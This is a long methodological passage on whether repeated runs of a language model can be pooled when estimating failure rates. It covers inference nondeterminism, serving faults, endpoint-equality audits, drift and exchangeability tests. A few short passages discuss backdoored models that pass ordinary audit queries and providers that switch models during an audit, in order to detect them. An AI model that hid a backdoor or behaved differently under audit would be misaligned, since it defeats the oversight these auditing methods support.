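The objection justifies only a demand to name the differences that might change a run's result and to check them. The fact that two machines are in different places is not by itself a reason against pooling their runs. If a sceptic says that the second machine runs the weights at lower precision, however, that is a good reason, and the evaluator should answer it with evidence.

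| Difference between runs | How it could affect the result | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | No known way | Record it, then pool |
| Seed | Changes the tokens the model picks | Vary it at random |
| Numerical precision | Changes the probabilities of the tokens | Ask the provider and compare rates |
| Server configuration | Can change the arithmetic | Keep it fixed, or report each one separately |
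| Hidden instructions or memory | Change the text that the model works from | Reset them before every run |
| Time of day | Can change the load and the machines in use | Spread runs over the day at random |

A comparison may find no difference because it has too few runs. With 100 runs on each of two set-ups and failure rates near 3%, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about 2.4 percentage points, so a true gap of two or three points would often go unnoticed. An evaluator who pools after such a comparison should report how large a gap the test could have detected.

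## How copies of a served model differ in practice

Some differences between copies, such as a new random seed, change only which tokens a run produces. These differences do not prevent pooling, because i.i.d. runs produce different tokens anyway. Other differences, such as a hidden instruction or a fault in the software that picks tokens, change the probability that a run fails. Runs that differ in this way can be pooled only if the change in probability is small compared with the standard error. An evaluator cannot tell which kind of difference is present by comparing two outputs, and so needs to know what causes each difference and how large its effects are.

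### One sum in two orders

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

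A smaller discrepancy can determine which token a model picks. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and token A's logit is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04.

- With the large term first, 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The same happens with the other three small terms, so the total is 10.0.
- With the small terms first, they add up to 0.16. Then 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

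If token B has a logit of 10.1, B has the higher logit under one order and A has it under the other, so the order determines which token the model picks at temperature zero.

At T = 1, if A and B are the only possible tokens, A's probability is 47.5% under one order and 52.5% under the other, so the same seed gives a different token about 5% of the time. If a run fails 4% of the time after A and 2% after B, its overall failure probability is 2.95% under one order and 3.05% under the other. Design A's standard error was 1.2 percentage points, so this gap of 0.1 points hardly matters for pooling. At temperature zero, however, the first token is fixed and so is everything after it, and the same rounding difference could turn an item that always passes into one that always fails.

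### Server load and answers at temperature zero

A graphics processor (GPU) often splits a long sum into parts, works on them at the same time and then combines the results. Thinking Machines Lab found that in the software that runs language models, the order of addition rarely depends on which part finishes first, although this was a common explanation for varying answers. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same results.

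The real cause is usually the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but a user who cannot see the other requests can get different answers to the same prompt.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

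The researchers then replaced the software with a batch-invariant version, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. Batch-invariant software was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has since reported minimal slowdown from batch-invariant software for its V4 models.

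If a scorer counted "New York City" as a failure, the failure rate in the original test would be 0.8%. That rate would depend on the mix of batch sizes during the test as well as on the model, since constant batch conditions would have produced either no failures or 1,000. Fixing the seed does not solve this problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random picks but not the arithmetic behind the probabilities.

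Evaluators usually test at higher temperatures, where the effect on probabilities matters more than the effect on one text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten exam questions on four models, batching each question with 1, 3, 7 or 15 others. They compared token probabilities only up to where the texts diverged, so the preceding text was always the same. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less.

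The formula for token probabilities helps explain this. At T = 1, a small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. The change is 0.25d for a token with a probability of 50% but only about 0.01d for one with a probability of 1%. A rare token that starts a failure therefore stays rare. Fu and colleagues still expect a non-negligible effect on text at ordinary temperatures, because most long answers include some uncertain choices. They measured token probabilities, not failure rates, so their results do not show whether these small changes cancel out or add up over a whole run.

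Benchmark scores can vary widely for the same reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all at temperature zero. With BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was practically zero.

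Chance differences in path could account for much of that spread, so it does not show that some of the 12 set-ups are better at mathematics. If rounding sent each problem down a random path, and every path had a 50% chance of a correct answer, the standard deviation would be √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. Problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always misses would reduce the standard deviation. To find out whether the set-ups have different success probabilities, a researcher would have to run each problem many times on each set-up with random sampling.

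### Numerical fingerprints

Batch size is one of several settings that affect the arithmetic. In *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, posted in December 2025, Naci Cankaya ran models in dozens of set-ups and found that repeating a calculation under fixed settings reproduced every bit in nearly all cases. Changing a setting often changed the result, but by the same amount each time. Cankaya proposes using these consistent rounding errors as a fingerprint, so that an inspector could check what hardware and software a data centre had used.

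The table gives the study's main results. "Attention" is the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it.

| Setting that changes | Does it leave a detectable trace? |
|---|---|
| Quantisation method, even at the same precision | Yes, and some differences show even if the inspector uses another type of GPU |
| Attention algorithm | Yes, even if the inspector uses another type of GPU |
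| Batch size while the model writes its answer | Yes, on the same type of GPU |
| Sharing each layer's calculations among several GPUs | Yes, on the same type of GPU |
| Version of the GPU maker's software | Yes, on the same type of GPU, if the update changed the relevant routines |
| Batch size while the model reads the prompt | No |
| Giving whole layers to different GPUs | No |

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, later revised the entry on reading the prompt. Batch size made no difference for prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens, but it could make a difference for shorter ones. Cankaya also found that cards of the same type, rented from two companies, gave identical outputs. Manufacturing differences between the cards therefore did not affect these results, which is strong evidence against the objection that physically distinct machines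 must behave differently.

Cankaya found that some routines for weights quantised to integers introduce real randomness, because they let parts of the processor add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. With the same quantised weights, Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one routine and exactly repeatable results with another.

Quantisation and numerical precision caused the largest numerical differences, followed by the attention algorithm and the type of GPU. Batch size caused some of the smallest. A major software update changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while a minor one changed nothing. An evaluator can use this ranking to decide which settings to ask a provider about first, but it does not measure how much each setting changes a failure rate.

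Batch-invariant software does not remove differences in results between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that removes them by using only arithmetic operations that every chip must round in the same way. Identical results across machines are therefore possible, but an evaluator cannot assume that a commercial service provides them.

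### Faults that affect only some requests

A serving fault can change failure probabilities by much more than rounding does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and says it aims for the same quality on all three.

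One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The failure rate for a given item could therefore depend on the date and on which company the evaluator used to reach the model.

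If a scenario fails 3% of the time on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones, the overall failure rate is 3.06% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted and 4.1% when 16% are. If each of 200 runs had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, there would be a 20% chance that none of them reached a wrong server.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, but some were affected much more than others. An agent's run can involve dozens of requests, and sticky routing would tend to keep them all on one kind of server. If it also sent separate runs from the same account to the same kind of server, their outcomes would be correlated, and the binomial standard error would be too small.

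Another fault was a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word. Because this directly altered the outcome probabilities, pooling runs from before and after the change would have mixed two versions of the model's behaviour under one name.

The remaining fault was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. This happened only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. Changing the batch size normally causes only tiny rounding differences, but here it affected whether the model could pick its most probable token. An evaluator therefore can't judge a difference harmless from its cause alone.

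Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, so a bad token did not always lead to a failed task. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

OpenAI found smaller problems when it investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it then removed. A fault in the method that restricts which tokens the model may pick affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence. The team also found two extra newline characters in the text sent to the model, but concluded that they did not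 affect performance. Copies that receive slightly different text can therefore still be pooled if someone has checked that the difference has no effect.

### Hidden instructions and unannounced updates

The instructions and settings around a model can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a later round of complaints to three changes in its products:

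- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The last change is the clearest example of a hidden instruction altering outcomes. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

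None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. An evaluator testing Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would not have encountered any of them, while a customer using Claude Code could have encountered two.

Outside companies that host open-weight models can make changes too. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin examined nine such companies in summer 2024, only two disclosed methods that alter a model's outputs. Together.ai mentioned quantisation, and Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching. To find undisclosed changes, an evaluator has to test for them.

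### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address to which users send requests for a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a way to check whether an endpoint gives the same distribution of answers as a trusted copy. An auditor sends the same prompts to both and compares the answers with a two-sample test. The auditor assumes that both samples come from one distribution and looks for evidence that they don't.

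Their preferred statistic is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy. For one prompt, let y and y′ be separate answers from the trusted copy, and z and z′ separate answers from the endpoint. Let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Apart from scaling, the distance is

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over possible answers. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answers match the trusted copy's answers as often as the trusted copy's answers match one another. All three averages are then equal, and D is zero. The test averages this distance over the prompts.

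With a limited sample, the estimated distance is rarely zero. To judge whether it is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. This assumes that, if both endpoints serve the same model, their answers to a prompt are exchangeable. Correlated answers, such as those from a sticky routing fault, would make the result unreliable.

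Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts asking for continuations of Wikipedia passages, with ten answers to each. The test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text) with a median power of 77.4%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference.

The results vary widely around the median. Auditors often receive ordinary text instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. The next table shows the power with ordinary text when the auditor expects Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

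| What the endpoint really serves | Power |
|---|---|
| The same model quantised to 8 bits | 7% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The much larger Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| The previous version, Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| The same model quantised to 4 bits | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, a different company's model | 100% |

The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a power of 7% means that it almost never notices 8-bit quantisation in this setting.

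Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11, or 35%, differed from Meta's published weights. They counted an endpoint only if it differed from the weights at both of two acceptable levels of numerical precision. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The audit took place in 2024, so the share may have changed since.

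Two endpoints can produce different distributions of text and still have the same failure rate, for example if they phrase their answers differently but solve just as many problems. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. A test that finds different distributions is therefore a reason to compare failure rates before pooling, but it does not rule pooling out.

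### Allowing for small changes

Evaluators usually want to know whether a change is large enough to matter. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this with an adjustable tolerance. The test compares scores for a behaviour, such as how toxic each answer is, rather than the text itself.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and sends each new group of prompts to both the original and the current model. The auditor uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier groups, to bet on how the models' scores will differ. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the difference exceeds the tolerance. The auditor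 can check after every group without raising the rate of false alarms.

Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from several models. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of the mildest changes to Llama 3 8B. In a translation task, with a tolerance equal to the effect of adding examples to the prompt, it nearly always detected a switch to a better model within 100 samples. An evaluator deciding whether to pool runs could score failures and set the tolerance at the largest difference acceptable in the final report. The test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that causes bad behaviour only after a particular phrase.

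### What a passed test leaves open

*Model Equality Testing*'s statistic can miss the difference between an endpoint that always fails and one that never does. Suppose an answer fails whenever its two tokens match. One endpoint answers AA or BB with equal probability, so it always fails, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability, so it never fails. Two answers match in one position on average, whether they come from the same endpoint or different ones, so the distance is D = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a distance of zero does not prove that two distributions are the same, although they found the statistic effective at detecting common changes.

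Mixed routing, in which only some requests go to a substitute model, is a more likely problem in practice. *KBF* (2026), which describes a way to audit resellers of model access, notes that detection depends on the share of requests that go to the substitute. If that share is π, the distance measured by Gao and colleagues' statistic is π² times its value under full substitution. When 10% of requests go to the substitute, the distance is 100 times smaller, so an auditor would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. The effect on the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to π, so a substitution that matters to customers can be very hard to detect from a small sample of text.

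A provider might also behave differently during an audit. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 study using the small model GPT-2, tested how many queries it takes to expose altered versions of a trusted model. The choice of queries mattered more than the kind of alteration. A provider that switched models to pass one kind of query failed as soon as the auditor mixed in other kinds. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single query designed to trigger the backdoor exposed it. No statistical test can rule out switching during the audit, so the study proposes adding a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced each response.

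Other auditing methods need less model output or cover new products, but they rely on the same kind of evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of single-token answers, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. It still needs a reference copy that the auditor trusts. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) checks the model behind a coding agent by recording the agent's actions on the user's computer, and describes its verdicts as behavioural evidence, not proof of which weights the service runs.

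For pooling, the most relevant comparison is between failure rates on the items the evaluator cares about. Gao and colleagues' method allows this if the auditor replaces the text with a pass-or-fail score. With failure probabilities p and q, the distance becomes 2(p − q)², which is zero only if p and q are equal. This comparison takes many runs when failures are rare. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 5% one with 80% power takes about 1,500 runs on each endpoint, whereas the text-based test always detected 4-bit quantisation with 250 answers.

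## Order effects and tests for them

A service can change while an evaluator is testing it. Early and late runs then have different failure probabilities, and a pooled count loses the information in their order. Evaluators can also cause order effects by how they set up the runs or decide when to stop.

### How order comes to matter

Drift is a change in a model's outcome probabilities over calendar time, for example after an unannounced software update. If the failure probability rises from 1% to 5% halfway through 200 runs, the pooled rate will be about 3%. No run had a 3% failure probability, and 3% is too low a forecast for the next run.

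Earlier runs can also affect later ones. An agent may save notes in a folder during one run and read them during the next if the evaluator does not empty the folder. Caching can link runs too. If a service uses each stored answer for ten runs, 200 runs contain only 20 fresh answers, and at a failure rate of 3% the standard error is 3.8 percentage points instead of 1.2.

Evaluators sometimes change the prompt after seeing results. Suppose an evaluator sees three failures in 50 runs, rewords an unclear instruction, and then sees none in 150 more. The pooled rate of 1.5% describes neither prompt, so the evaluator should treat the two versions as different items.

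Stopping early can distort the rate too. Suppose a model fails 3% of its runs and each evaluator stops at the first failure. An evaluator who stops after n runs reports a rate of 1/n. With p as the true failure probability, the average reported rate is

−( p / (1 − p) ) × ln p

which is 10.8%, more than three times the true rate. The completed records are not exchangeable, because pass, pass, fail can occur but fail, pass, pass cannot. The Beta rule for forecasting needs no correction, however, as long as the decision to stop depended only on results already in the record.

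### An alternating sequence

In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines a coin whose first 20 tosses are HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Schwarz thinks the next toss is more likely to be heads than tails, because the pattern may continue. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads and ten tails, heads and tails seem equally likely.

Exchangeability does not allow these two forecasts to differ, because the records have the same totals. Schwarz concludes that "rational priors are not exchangeable."

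A similar pattern can arise in practice if a provider alternates requests between two servers and a fault on one of them makes an item fail. An evaluator will then see pass, fail, pass, fail. After 20 such results, few evaluators would forecast a 50% chance of failure on the next run.

Some of de Finetti's followers reply that a weaker symmetry would be enough. They might require only that a record's probability stays the same when the record starts later, or when its results are reordered without changing the number of each kind of transition between neighbouring results. Schwarz doubts that a rational person's beliefs have even these symmetries, because the person should take seriously many fixed patterns as well as chance processes.

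Schwarz also partly defends exchangeability. No person could store a separate probability for every possible sequence of even 50 tosses, but a Beta distribution needs only two numbers. People with limited memory may therefore need exchangeable beliefs in practice, even if an ideal reasoner would not have them.

### The game of red or blue

Gillies makes a related objection in *The subjective theory* with a game of red or blue. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin and keeps a score that starts at zero, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. After each toss, the result is blue if the score is zero or more and red if it is negative.

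Although the tosses are independent, the colours are not, because a score far above zero guarantees a long stretch of blue. In about 8% of games, the first 100 colours are all blue.

Suppose a game begins with 100 blues and then two reds. The score must now be −2, so the next result is certain to be red. Someone who judges the colours exchangeable and starts from a uniform prior gives red a probability of only 3/104, or 2.9%. Playing for longer does not solve the problem, because the share of blues never converges.

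The objection concerns someone who sees only the colours, so a follower of de Finetti does not meet it by answering that nobody who knew the rules would judge the colours exchangeable. Gillies concludes that it is safe to assume exchangeability only where there is already good reason to think the events are objectively independent. If Gillies is right, de Finetti cannot use exchangeability in place of objective independence.

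### Why updating cannot reveal order dependence

An evaluator might hope that enough data would correct a mistaken judgement of exchangeability. Bayesian updating cannot do this. Let x be the record so far and y a possible record of future runs. The updated probability of y is

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

Under exchangeability, both probabilities on the right depend only on the number of runs and failures. Rearranging x therefore never changes the forecast. Rearranging y does not change it either, so the evaluator's beliefs about future runs are still exchangeable after any amount of evidence.

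The busy service described earlier fails 55% of the time after a failure and 5% of the time after a pass, with an overall rate of 10%. An exchangeable forecast will settle near 10% and stay there, although the real chance keeps switching between 5% and 55%. By de Finetti's theorem, the forecaster was certain from the start that, in the long run, failures would follow failures no more often than they follow passes. No amount of data can change that forecast, because the forecaster gave the alternative zero probability, just as the earlier prior did for every rate except 10% and 90%.

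### Mixed priors and outside checks

One reply is to give order-dependent hypotheses some weight from the start. Schwarz suggests mixing a limited list of patterned sequences with ordinary chance hypotheses.

A very small prior weight on strict alternation can be enough to change the forecast. Suppose strict alternation, starting with either result, has a prior probability of one in a million, and the rest goes to an exchangeable prior with a uniform latent rate. Schwarz's alternating record has a probability of 10! 10! / 21!, or about one in 3.9 million, under the exchangeable prior and 1/2 under strict alternation. After the 20 tosses, the probability of strict alternation is 66% and the forecast for heads is 83%. After the irregular record, strict alternation is impossible and the forecast is 50%.

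Mixing also has drawbacks. It can detect only the kinds of dependence that the evaluator included, and it can lead to mistaken forecasts when the runs are independent. *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024) examines people who start out unsure whether a process is independent, "streaky" (tending to repeat) or "switchy" (tending to alternate). When they observe an independent process, they move towards the truth, but they rule out streaky hypotheses faster than switchy ones, so most of them expect too many switches in the meantime. If their memory is limited, the error can persist however much data they see.

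The other reply is to forecast with the exchangeable model and check it separately. A permutation test performs this check without a prior or a list of rival hypotheses.

### A permutation test for 200 runs

Suppose design A's six failures all fall in the last 100 of its 200 runs. Under exchangeability, every way of placing six failures among 200 runs is equally probable. The chance that all six land in the second half is therefore

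C(100, 6) / C(200, 6) = 1,192,052,400 / 82,408,626,300

or about 1.4%. The calculation does not require the evaluator to know the failure rate. An evaluator who would have been equally suspicious of six failures in the first half should double the figure to 2.9%. This is moderate evidence that something changed, and the evaluator should look for a cause before reporting 3%.

The evaluator must choose the pattern before looking at the results. Someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

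The test is also weak when failures are rare. If the failure probability rises from 1% to 5% at the halfway point, the most likely result is one failure in the first half and five in the second. Under exchangeability, at least five of six failures would fall in the second half 10.6% of the time, so most evaluators would not consider this result significant. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few failures to detect an order effect.

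Comparing halves would also usually miss the busy service, because its overall failure rate is steady. Counting how often one failure directly follows another works better. If 20 of 200 runs fail, the average under exchangeability is 1.9 such cases, while the busy service would produce about 11. To estimate how likely exchangeable runs are to give a count at least as high as the one observed, a computer can shuffle the record thousands of times. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) presents a method that checks the shuffles one at a time, so the computer can stop early when the answer is clear.

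### Daily and weekly cycles

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, used a permutation test to look for regular cycles. They gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 out of 1, with no significant trend over time.

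Tschisgale and Wulff then measured how strongly the ten-run averages rose and fell at different frequencies. For comparison, they shuffled the averages 1,000 times, which removes any real cycle. Six peaks exceeded the level that shuffled data reached only 5% of the time. They attribute these peaks to a daily rhythm that varies over the week, and calculate that the peaks account for about 20% of the variance in the averages.

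This is weaker evidence than it appears. The 5% threshold applies to each frequency separately, and the analysis covered about 87 frequencies, so about four would exceed it by chance. The spread of the averages also makes a cycle of the reported size unlikely. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.082. The published figures imply an actual value of about 0.083. Real cycles that accounted for a fifth of the variance would have raised it to about 0.09.

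Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread runs evenly over one or more full weeks. This is still sensible because their data do not rule out smaller cycles, and their suggested cause, heavier demand at busy times, is plausible. They also recommend repeating the study on a locally hosted model, where other users cannot affect the load.

### Tests that allow early stopping

An ordinary permutation test assumes the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who repeats the test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this with a betting game like the one in Richter and colleagues' audit. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) tests exchangeability this way, with bets that are fair if the runs are exchangeable.

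Fair bets are hard to find because exchangeability allows any failure rate. Betting that the next run will fail is favourable if the rate is high, and betting that it will pass is favourable if the rate is low. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing exchangeability* that a player who bets on one run at a time, and whose bets must not be favourable at any failure rate, can never make a profit.

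*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) avoids this problem by taking runs two at a time. In a simple version, the player ignores pairs with two passes or two failures and bets on the order of the results in each remaining pair. Under exchangeability, fail–pass and pass–fail are equally likely, whatever the failure rate. On the busy service, fail–pass is eleven times as likely as pass–fail if the run just before the pair failed. A player who stakes half the current capital on fail–pass each time this happens multiplies that capital by 1.5 with every correct bet, so eight correct bets in a row multiply the starting capital by 25.6.

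Ramdas and colleagues take a different approach, which compares the whole record under two explanations:

R = (average probability of the record over all Markov chains) / (highest probability of the record under any constant failure rate)

The average uses a fixed weighting of the possible chains, and R is never larger with the constant rate that best fits the record than with the true rate. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20 if the evaluator rejects exchangeability when R reaches 20. If the runs come from a Markov chain that is not i.i.d., R will eventually pass any threshold, except in special cases such as a chain that gets stuck on one outcome.

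The table applies their formula to four records of 200 runs.

| Record | R after 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Six failures, none next to each other | 0.008 |
| Six failures in a row at the end | About 6.5 million |
| A typical record from the busy service, with 20 failures, 11 of them directly after another failure | About 30,000 |
| Two passes, then two failures, repeated 50 times | 0.006 |

The first value would be the same if all six failures fell in the second half, because R depends only on how often each outcome follows the other. The permutation test gave that record a probability of 1.4%, so a test designed for one kind of order effect can miss another. The last record has a perfect pattern, but R does not detect it because passes and failures each follow a pass about half the time. Ramdas and colleagues use this pattern as an example and extend their test to chains in which each outcome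 depends on more than one earlier outcome.

### What no test can detect

No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin that has one bias on the first toss and a different bias on all the others. The tosses are not exchangeable, but a single result gives almost no information about the first bias. An evaluator has the same problem if only the first run uses a freshly started server.

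A test on a single infinite sequence of runs cannot distinguish exchangeability from i.i.d. sampling. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when runs are i.i.d., whatever the failure rate. By de Finetti's theorem, the probability of any event under exchangeability is an average of its i.i.d. probabilities at different failure rates, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most 5% for exchangeable runs. As Vovk explains, any result that rejects one assumption therefore also rejects the other.

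Ramdas and colleagues give an example like the earlier bag of coins, with rates of 30% and 70%. A single sequence looks exactly like i.i.d. data with one of those rates, and only further sequences could show that the rate varies between sequences. Likewise, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's failure rate differs from day to day needs groups of runs from several days, because adding runs to one series under constant conditions can't reveal such a difference.

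### Two studies with order built into the design

In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) tested whether two chatbots would keep following an instruction after an unrelated request. In each trial, Sato asked for a shopping-cart program and told the chatbot to store money only in whole units such as cents. Sato then asked for an unrelated feature and, finally, to see the full program. Sato ran all ten trials on Claude Sonnet 5 before the ten on ChatGPT 5.5. The program still followed the instruction in all 15 trials that Sato could judge.

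Running one model after the other confounds model with order, so a difference in results could come from either. Sato acknowledges this and does not compare the models. The web interfaces did not show the exact version of each model, and Sato did not record the time of day, the gaps between trials or whether trials shared a browser session. So nobody can now check whether the service changed partway through or whether something carried over between trials.

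In a second set of ten trials, Sato replaced the unrelated request with an instruction to reorganise the program. The original instruction survived in all eight trials that could be judged. If the trials in each set were independent, the 95% upper limits on the probability of losing the instruction would be 18% for the first set and 31% for the second. Pooling all 23 would have lowered the limit to 12%. Sato declined to pool them because the requests and the checking procedures differed. This was the right decision, since the 12% limit depends on the assumption that both requests carry the same risk.

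Jhang (2026) took more precautions in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which examined whether asking a model for several estimates improves its probability judgements. Jhang made every call separately, with no shared history, shuffled the order of the calls using a recorded seed, and documented decisions about stopping.

One of the tested configurations, Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting, needed a second execution window. The first window contained 3,049 runs and the second, which opened on 5 November 2026, contained 653. Jhang did not assign runs to the windows at random, so the windows differ in item schedule position as well as in time. A difference in error between them could come from harder items or from a change in the service.

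Jhang repeated some items, but both runs of each repeated item fell in the same window, so the repeats cannot separate the two explanations. Jhang therefore treats differences between the windows as exploratory. Rerunning a random sample of the first window's items in the second would have compared the windows directly.

### Interleaving, randomising and recording times

Suppose two equally reliable models run on a service whose failure rate rises from 2% to 6% at noon. An evaluator who tests the first model in the morning and the second in the afternoon will find rates of about 2% and 6%, a false difference between the models. If the evaluator interleaves the runs, switching between the models throughout the day, both rates will be about 4%.

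Strict alternation is risky, though. If the provider alternates requests between two servers, one model may always reach the first server and the other the second. Choosing the order at random within each pair of runs prevents this.

The same method works for design B's 40 scenarios. The evaluator can divide the test into five rounds and run every scenario once per round, in a new random order each time. This spreads the runs more evenly than shuffling all 200 runs together, which would on average leave about two scenarios with all five runs in the same half of the test. Design A has only one scenario, so its runs can't be interleaved with others, but the evaluator can still spread them over different hours and days.

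Interleaving makes comparisons fair, but to detect whether the service changed, the evaluator also needs to record each run's timestamp, model snapshot, session, prompt version and any retries. The evaluator should also fix the prompt and the stopping rule before the first run, and clear saved files and conversation history between runs.

With these records, anyone can test for order effects later. When a test has several scenarios, the shuffles should move outcomes only between runs of the same scenario. Otherwise, a harder scenario that happened to run late could look like drift.

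## Pooling runs from different items

Some scenarios are harder than others, whatever order they are run in. In design B, five of the six failures came from one of the 40 scenarios. If all 200 runs were exchangeable, every placement of the six failures would be equally probable. Only 40 × 195 = 7,800 of the 82 billion placements put five failures on one scenario, so the chance of this is about one in 10.6 million. Runs of the scenario that always failed are therefore not interchangeable with runs of scenarios that always passed.

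The 40 scenarios are still related, because they test one model for one kind of behaviour. Partial exchangeability covers cases like this, in which groups of outcomes differ but carry information about one another.

### De Finetti's two coins

De Finetti introduced the idea in 1938 with an example that Fortini and Petrone quote. If two coins look exactly alike, a person may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, the tosses form two separate exchangeable sequences, and one coin's results do not affect forecasts for the other. If the coins look almost alike, tosses of one coin still affect forecasts for the other, but less directly.

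For example, suppose one kind of coin lands heads 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time. Coins A and B are each equally likely to be either kind, and there is an 80% chance that they are the same kind. Before any tosses, the forecast for heads is 50% for each coin. After coin A lands heads once, the forecast rises to 68% for coin A and 61% for coin B, because B is probably the same kind as A.

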